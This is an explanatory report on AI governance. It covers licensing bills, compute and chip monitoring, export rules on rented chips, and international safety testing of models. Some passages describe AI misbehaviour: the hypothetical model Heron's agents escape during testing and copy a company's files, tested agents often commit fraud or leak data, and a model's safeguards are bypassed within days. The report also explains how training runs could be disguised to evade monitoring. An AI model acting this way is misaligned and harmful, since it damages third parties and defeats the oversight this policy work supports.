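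By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's filing process, so requiring approval before launch doesn't have to halt an industry. But the tests mostly concern what a model says, especially about politics. A model highly capable of hacking into power stations could pass them by giving acceptable answers. The rules also don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

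In the United States, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the strictest system. Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would grant charters to smaller ones. High-risk models would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could directly trigger a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) compares the system to federal licensing of national banks.

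Jayapal's framework goes well beyond safety. Companies couldn't own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. They would have to give a union representative a seat on the board and renew their charters every ten years. She hasn't yet defined an "AI company", so it is unclear how many ordinary software firms would need a charter.

#### Three objections

Licensing could protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose that preparing applications and running the required tests costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. It is therefore hard to tell whether large developers support regulation for safety or for their own advantage. The 2023 paper had several co-authors who worked at OpenAI. The draft FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. These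 exemptions will become riskier as algorithms become more efficient and small companies can afford to train dangerous models.

A harder problem is that regulators lack good enough evidence to decide whether to license a model. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with those who didn't, but testers can't rule out a dangerous ability in an AI model that way. Fable's safeguards survived thousands of hours of testing, and then someone found a way around them within days. A licensing authority would have faced the same uncertainty. It might refuse too many models, because the public blames officials more readily for approving a product that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one.

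This objection is strong against a licence that permanently declares a model safe, but weaker against one that lets a developer release the model to a few hundred vetted users first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Staged release would also give regulators some of the evidence they lack.

The third objection is that developers will move abroad. Whether they would depends on what the licence covers. A company can escape a licence for training by training in another country, if it can get enough chips there. A licence for sales would apply wherever the company is based, and the EU already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Few commercial developers would give up the American market to avoid a test. But a sales licence wouldn't cover a foreign developer that gives its weights away.

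#### Notification instead of a licence

Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposed a narrower rule in November 2026. He argues that releasing a capable enough model changes the danger others face before any crime or reportable accident occurs. Developers would have to confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. These duties would apply only if a model had serious hacking ability and its release would foreseeably expose others to harm, Biometric Update reports.

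Fusco would have a model assessed together with the safeguards and tools it will be used with, and reassessed after an update or a failed safeguard. That suits a case like Fable's, where the underlying model hadn't changed but its safeguards proved weaker than expected. His plan would burden small developers less than a general licence would. But a regulator who receives a notification would still need some way to stop a developer who has assessed the risks badly.

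### What Congress might pass

None of the American proposals had become law by 1 December 2026.

| Proposal | Strongest power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | In a House committee |
| November redraft of the FRONTIER Act | More incident reports and audits | Summary only, no bill text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown order from Homeland Security | In a House committee |
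| Anthropic's draft bill | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Approval before a company can operate | Not yet a bill |

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is whether it should override state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Supporters want to spare developers from following 50 sets of rules, while critics say it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*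 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The November elections improved the prospects for stronger rules. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act, joins the House Democratic leadership in January. He wants the current Congress to pass his bill before it ends on 3 January, when unpassed bills expire.

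Trump can still veto bills the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. This threshold favours measures with support from both parties, such as audits and incident reports, over Jayapal's charters. Lau and colleagues expect that states could move faster than Congress, and Democrats gained full control of six more states.

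### One model under three regimes

Calder, an invented American company worth $20 billion, earns $3 billion a year and sells its models in Europe. It has trained a new model, Heron, with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. During a test, Heron's agents escape and copy files from a delivery company, which spends $200,000 cleaning up. Calder's testers also find that Heron can discover serious flaws in the software that runs power grids. Calder adds a filter that blocks most requests to find such flaws and plans to launch Heron in May.

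Under California's law, Calder may not have to report the escape, because it injured nobody and the agents may not have deceived anyone. The company publishes its report on Heron and launches on time if its own safety plan allows the launch. If it has broken the plan, the state can fine it $1 million for each violation, about three hours of its revenue.

The EU's rules are more demanding. Calder has to notify the Commission that Heron is above the compute threshold, then assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks. If it has signed the EU's code of practice, it should probably report the escape within days, though it might argue that the duty doesn't yet apply to a model it hasn't put on the market. Calder can still launch Heron in May without waiting for approval. But the Commission can restrict Heron in Europe if it decides the filter is too weak, and it can fine Calder up to $90 million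 for breaking the rules.

Under Jayapal's framework, Calder needs a charter from Congress before it can do business. Government testers then examine Heron in an isolated facility, and Calder cannot go ahead with the May launch until they decide. They find that the filter fails once in every 200 attempts. They have to decide whether that is good enough, knowing that a determined attacker will try thousands of times and that grid operators could use the same model to find and repair flaws in their systems first.

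The charter gives officials the best chance of stopping a dangerous launch, but also the most ways to make a serious mistake. All three regimes depend on Calder to disclose that it has trained Heron. If Calder keeps the model secret and uses it only internally, the regulators may have nothing to examine.

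## Monitoring chips and computing power

A company can keep a new model secret, but training one takes thousands of chips, which leave traces in sales records, rental bills and electricity use. Governments could use these traces to find large unreported training runs. They could also allow access to chips only for those who follow the rules, as Belfield proposes.

Sastry and colleagues made an early case for governing AI through computing power in a 2024 study. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the reasoning: large training runs need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide, governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations in a run to estimate roughly how capable the model will be. Training data and algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them.

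The chips also come from very few places. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced ones.

### Two ways to measure a training run

Take a model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

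This relies on what the developer says about the model, but a regulator can check it against the hardware. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer needs:

6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 19,000 chips

Together, those chips would run for about 41 million chip-hours. A developer that was billed for that many but reported only a quarter as much training would need to explain the difference.

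The hardware estimate is approximate. It assumes the chips run at about 40% of the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. If the true figure were between 30% and 50%, the same bill would correspond to a run of 4.4 to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is good enough to show that a run was well above 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether a run close to that level was above or below it.

### Where to set the threshold

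The example run is six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below California's 10²⁶, so the developer would have extra duties in Europe and none under SB 53. The compute also depends on the model's design, because many models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one used 50 billion of its 500 billion weights for each token, the formula would give 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

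A regulator also has to decide whether to raise or lower a compute threshold over time. According to Ansari, training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold increase in two years. A threshold that covers only the largest models today could soon cover dozens of ordinary ones, so Erben and colleagues, whose advice Ansari reports, would raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ FLOP. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A government therefore can't use a single threshold both to watch only the few leading developers and to catch every model able to help with a cyberattack, because the first goal calls for raising it over time and the second for lowering it.

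The European Commission can change its threshold without the full legislative process, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, but the AI Act doesn't include a formula for doing so. The EU also has no independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

### What cloud companies already know

Cloud companies keep much of the information a regulator would need, because they use it to bill customers and detect fraud. They know which chips a customer rented, for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity they used. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. But it covers only rented chips, so a developer with its own data centre would have to report on itself, and no single cloud company can see what a customer has rented elsewhere.

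A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds for both computing clusters and training runs. A cluster had to be reported if it had fast network connections and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The 19,000 chips in the example would have been far below that. The training run would not have had to be reported either, because the threshold for runs was 10²⁶ FLOP.

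Software can help a cloud company work out what its customers are doing. Researchers have trained classifiers on records of power use, network traffic and chip activity that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged could be false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 large jobs, of which 1,000 are AI training, and the classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong. It would find 950 of the training jobs but also flag 4,950 others. Nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers work when customers disguise their jobs.

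Metering electricity is a cruder method that also works for private data centres. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 19,000-chip run would draw about 27 megawatts. A power company would notice that much demand, but it couldn't tell whether the data centre was being used to train a model or simulate the climate. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

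### Checking customers

Banks have to find out who their customers are before opening an account. Cloud companies could do the same before renting out large amounts of compute, checking who ultimately owns the customer and how it plans to use the compute.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a first warning might come at 3.5 million. The cloud company wouldn't have to look at the customer's code or data. But a customer could split its work among several companies and stay below the warning level at each, unless the companies compared their totals.

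### Registering and locating chips

A chip registry would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. This is the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Inspectors could check the registry without examining every chip. If 5% of the chips listed at a site were missing, a random sample of 60 entries would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

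Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server can also help show where the chip is. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

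If a chip replied quickly enough to a server in Singapore, the reply time would rule out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, but wouldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or Malaysia. Timings from several servers would narrow down the location. Slow networks make a chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest operator may sometimes fail the check. A smuggler can't make a signal travel faster than light, but could try to extract the chip's key and put it in another machine near the server.

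Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimate that several dozen servers could verify the locations of chips for less than $1 million over several years. But knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. A chip in an approved data centre in Singapore could be working for a customer in Beijing.

### Meters and locks inside the chip

A meter built into the chip could count its operations directly, even in a private data centre. Ansari compares three designs:

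- Existing counters. The H100 already counts operations to help engineers find faults, and a regulator could use those figures. This is the cheapest design but the easiest to cheat, because the makers never meant the counters to resist tampering.
- A separate security processor. It would sit in a sealed case with the AI chip, watch everything going in and out, and erase its secrets if someone broke the seal. One strong case is easier to protect than many small parts, but it might slow the chip down.
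- Thousands of tiny locks. Each would control an essential part of the chip and use up an allowance as the chip worked. When the allowance ran out, that part would stop until an authority renewed it.

The locks would take up little space on a chip. Petrie's design uses about 40,000 transistors per lock, so 10,000 locks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects each lock would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

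The same hardware could enforce a licence. In one scheme from RAND, a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so the example cluster of 19,000 chips would do the work of 190.

These chips would not have to be impossible to break into. A company trying to avoid a fee will mostly look for flaws in the software. A well-funded criminal group might attack the hardware, and a government laboratory could open a chip and rewire it, though doing that to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari thinks that, against governments, it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence an inspector could find. A more serious danger is that a state might plant a weakness at the factory, affecting every chip in a production run.

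### Which mechanisms exist

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The ratings below are from April 2026.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Ready | Omit private data centres |
| Electricity monitoring | Ready for rough detection | Can't identify the type of work |
| Visits to data centres | Ready | Need many staff and aren't continuous |
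| Customer checks | Needs engineering | Customers can split their work |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering | Secure chip identities need more research |
| Location checks by software | Needs engineering | Possible spoofing |
| On-chip metering | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Records proving how a model was trained | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Several governments jointly approving each run | Speculative | No prototype |

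The mechanisms that are ready now mostly depend on cooperative companies or site visits. The ones that matter most for a treaty, because they would still work against a determined cheat, are the furthest from completion. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without them.

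Ansari based the ratings on a review of published research, not new experiments, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some of the ratings are already out of date. By December 2026, the United States had made customer checks part of its export rules, and Nvidia was requiring some customers to install location software.

### The American rule on rented chips

In October 2023, the United States banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether the rule covered chips that a Chinese company would only rent. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

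On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or other listed countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The list also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

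Total processing performance is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

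With 750 chips, a company could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days, less than 4% of the example run. Finishing that run would take more than six years, so the limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model on chips rented at one data centre. It still leaves plenty of computing power for adapting and running existing models.

#### Following the customer

The rule makes suppliers responsible for learning about their customers' customers. They must ask a foreign data centre whether any of its customers belong to companies from the listed countries, and keep the answers. If the data centre won't say, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that a supplier can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" includes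 being aware of a high probability.

The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that starts renting chips to a Chinese company years later must first get a licence, and one that already does so must get a licence within 90 days to continue. A Chinese company cannot easily avoid the limit by paying a Malaysian firm to train a model for it, because the rule covers training on another company's behalf. An exception allows unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Operators must notify the department before using the exception, but someone would still have to check that the chips were not used for anything else.

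Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on who received which products, how many and where. These reports give the government something like a partial chip registry. But the reporting requirements listed by National Law Review don't include serial numbers, so inspectors couldn't use the reports to identify a particular chip.

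#### Doubts about the legal basis

The rule departs from the Commerce Department's earlier view that cloud computing is a service outside the export rules. That view also cast doubt on the department's order against Fable 5. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. It now argues that the 2023 rule covered rented chips all along, which would mean that companies had been breaking the law for three years.

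### Bills that would make the controls law

Congress could settle the legal question. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. The bills weren't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

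The Chip Security Act, the measure most directly related to monitoring, would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that included Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described the ban as permanent, but Eastland's slightly later report gives a minimum of 18 months. The MATCH Act deals with the machines that make chips. Under it, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on foreign companies if necessary.

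A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Its position weakened after reports that a large customer in Singapore, Megaspeed, had helped supply restricted chips to China. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

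Huang also argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the Chinese technology company, a protected market in which to improve its own chips. That would make monitoring harder, because American law can require a location check on Nvidia's chips, but Huawei has no reason to build one into its own. The more the United States restricts the supply of chips to China, the fewer Chinese training runs it can observe through the hardware.

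### Nvidia's location checks

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began requiring foreign "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to install the previously optional Fleet Intelligence software. A small program on each server reports on the chips' condition, and Nvidia combines these reports with communication delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

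PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the location estimates are said to be about as accurate as locating a computer from its internet address. That is usually enough to identify a country but not a building. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

The software can also confirm a chip's identity. The chip measures its own settings, signs the result with a key based on its hardware, and sends it to Nvidia, which compares it with the expected values. Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but it can't confirm their identity this way.

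Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing to install it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. By comparison, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. Fleet Intelligence also relies on Nvidia to police its own paying customers. American inspectors can ask for the location data, but they would learn little about a data centre that never installed the program.

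### Compute used after training

A training threshold doesn't count the computing power used to run a model after training, though using more of it can make the model much better at difficult tasks. A model with 500 billion weights uses about 10¹² FLOP for each token it produces. A 1,000-token answer takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, while a million tokens of reasoning take 10¹⁸, or about 40 minutes on one chip at the earlier speed. With the longer reasoning, the model might find a software flaw it would otherwise miss, but its training compute is the same.

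Developers can also improve a model through further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. In the example, that would be under 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 190 chips for 90 days. Ansari agrees with critics that tracking every such project would be impractical.

A developer could also keep a large model private and sell a smaller one distilled from it. Training a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Regulators could close this gap by adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total. That would work when a company distills its own model, but a company that had secretly distilled a competitor's would be very unlikely to report it.

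Lowering the threshold isn't a good solution. Puri, another researcher Ansari cites, found that models well below current thresholds can be dangerous, but that a limit low enough to cover them would disrupt much harmless research and business. A compute threshold is better used to decide which models to examine first, since a model below it may still be dangerous.

### Training across many sites

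Chips normally have to exchange data constantly during training, so developers put them in one place. Sending all 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, which is far too slow if the chips have to share their results every few seconds. But newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. INTELLECT-1's developers combined theirs only once every 38 minutes.

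Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the example run. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training, but if they improve quickly, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

Splitting a run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. A run that needs 19,000 chips could use 40 data centres with 475 each, all below the American limit for rented compute. The limit would still legally apply, because the rule adds together data centres that share work, but someone would have to discover the connection. A RAND calculation shows how a developer could have disguised BLOOM's training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP, each small enough to avoid attention.

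Distributed training therefore most affects methods that monitor a single building, such as tracking its electricity use. Chip registries and customer checks should be less affected, provided cloud companies share their records. The political scientist Milton Mueller thinks even this is unrealistic. He argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that controlling it would mean controlling nearly all computing. His argument is strong against a plan to monitor every use of AI, but a company would still have trouble collecting 19,000 of the most advanced chips without any supplier noticing.

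### Protecting trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from another company's computing records. A sudden jump in chip-hours might reveal that a new model was coming, and the way the chips were connected could hint at how the developer was training it. Sastry and colleagues also warn of threats to personal privacy and of governments misusing a registry.

How much monitoring reveals depends on what data it collects. A customer's total chip-hours reveal little, especially if the cloud company reports them only after the customer crosses a threshold. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence program collects data about the machines and not about customers' models, and it has published the program's code so that others can check.

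Checking what the chips are computing is more intrusive. In principle, a secure area inside the chip could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. But according to Ansari, the available versions didn't work across many chips at once, so they couldn't verify a frontier training run. Until they can, an inspector who wants to know what a data centre is training may have to look at the developer's code.

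Foreign governments also worry that if American companies collect location data from data centres around the world, the US government will learn a good deal about other countries' computing power. If the chips also need regular permission to work, the US government could switch them off during a dispute. One proposal is to require approval from a majority of an agreed group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

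## Coordinated safety testing

Chip records can show how much computing power a developer used, but finding out what the finished model can do requires testing it. In coordinated testing, public institutes and outside evaluators examine AI models and share their methods or results. The best-funded public tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government set up in 2023.

Testing can start without a treaty or a new law. Britain's AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, although the country has no major developer of its own. Few companies train frontier models, so a handful of willing firms and governments is enough to begin.

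The other approaches also depend on test results. A regulator can't sensibly license a model, or judge whether a compute threshold is too high, without knowing what models of that size can do. Power companies and hospitals need the same information to prepare for a new kind of attack. Results could also help governments agree on how serious the threat is, which Stewart considered a condition for acting together. Developers already test their own models, but OpenAI accepts that outside testers add protection against "self-confirmation".

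### From access to a published result

A typical pre-release test has six steps:

1. The developer and the tester agree on which version of the model to test, for how long, and what the tester may publish.
2. The developer gives the tester access, usually over a secure connection, so the weights stay on its own machines.
3. The tester builds a harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and limits how long it can continue.
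4. The model attempts the tasks. The tester varies the instructions and tools to get its best performance, which is called elicitation. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.
5. People or other AI models score the attempts, and read the transcripts for problems that a score would miss.
6. The tester reports to the developer, which may fix problems and request redactions before either of them publishes the results.

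OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) as well as the final candidates for launch. The testers included the American and British institutes and two specialist organisations, METR and Apollo Research, according to OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

The access evaluators need depends on the question they are trying to answer. To learn whether a model could hack a power company, they need a version without safety filters, because the filters would hide the ability. Checking a company's claims about its own safety requires more than access to the model. METR says that when it reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. To find out whether training has taught a model to deceive people, evaluators also need training records and the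 model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Testers also need early access to models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version miss some of the worst risks, because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, and testers can't learn that from the model alone.

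### The ten-member network

In 2024, governments created the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China isn't a member, though it has separate talks with the US. The network mostly works on how to test models, and its members get access to unreleased models through their own arrangements with developers.

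Two competent laboratories can get different results from the same test. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will probably record a failure. A laboratory that allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Unless both publish the number of attempts, a reader might think they had tested different models.

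The network held its first joint exercise in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and its abilities in several languages. The second exercise, in Paris in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages.

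According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants concluded from these exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". They focused the third exercise on this problem, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. UK AISI lists nine participating members, not including the United States.

#### Agents in nine languages

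The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People then checked those judgments in their own languages.

The agents often behaved unsafely. In English they passed about 40% of the tests overall. The best score in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Even on the combinations of model and risk with the highest scores, they passed only 60 to 70% of the tests, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

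The AI judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, usually because the judge was too lenient. Institutes therefore can't save on staff simply by using more AI judges, at least for this kind of test.

#### Hacking tests and broken machines

The UK, Australia and the EU ran the other part, which tested two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They began with the same settings, giving each model ten attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed some settings to see how the results differed.

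Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. An institute that tested both models at the same temperature could therefore misjudge which was better at hacking.

The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Suppose a model solved 40 tasks out of 100 and met a fault on 24 of its 60 failures. It scores 40% if the institute counts those 24 as failures, and about 53% (40 ÷ 76) if the institute leaves them out. A regulator with a limit of 50% would approve the model at the first score and reject it at the second.

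UK AISI's summary doesn't name the models or compare the institutes' scores. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The exercise therefore helped test designers more than governments deciding whether a particular model was safe.

#### What the members agreed in 2026

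The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, around the time its members met in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable tasks, make results comparable, get a model's best performance, and keep useful records. It is meant mainly for independent evaluators and is not binding on them.

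Individual members also published views on open questions. Singapore's institute asked how to test a complete product, with its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon, bypass safeguards or train a model on the answers. France's advised evaluators with little time or computing power to start with tests that need little of either, and to ask what result would change a decision. The members plan to work next on agents, which caused most of the problems in the 2025 exercise.

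### How Britain lost and regained access

AISI depends on American goodwill to test American models before release. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, and for the first time AISI had no chance to test one of the company's models beforehand, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, but that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

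On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The official said this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, but neither company would comment.

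A government that learns of a software flaw first can repair its own systems before others know about it. But British hospitals and power companies run much of the same software and need the same warning. A US review could also use up the time for testing before release. Under Trump's June order, American officials may examine a model for up to 30 days before release. If a developer gives them the model 30 days before launch and they take the full time, AISI can't begin until the model is public.

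The companies had no published legal duty to comply. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so they had some reason to heed a White House request. Britain's membership of the testing network couldn't guarantee its access, which depended on voluntary agreements with companies.

The administration reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list the others.

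NDTV Profit reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI kept its staff, money and expertise throughout the dispute, but it couldn't test a model it was denied access to.

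### Evaluators inside the companies

Institutes usually get access to a model late and work from outside the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators could watch a model's training, question staff and investigate problems that never appear in the finished product.

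#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting company with which it already had a joint business group. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have significant other business with the company it assesses, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

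METR, a non-profit, has a more independent position. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or some details of how the models are built. METR can publish its findings without permission, and if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much text, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

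Most evaluators won't get those terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three levels of access and that METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

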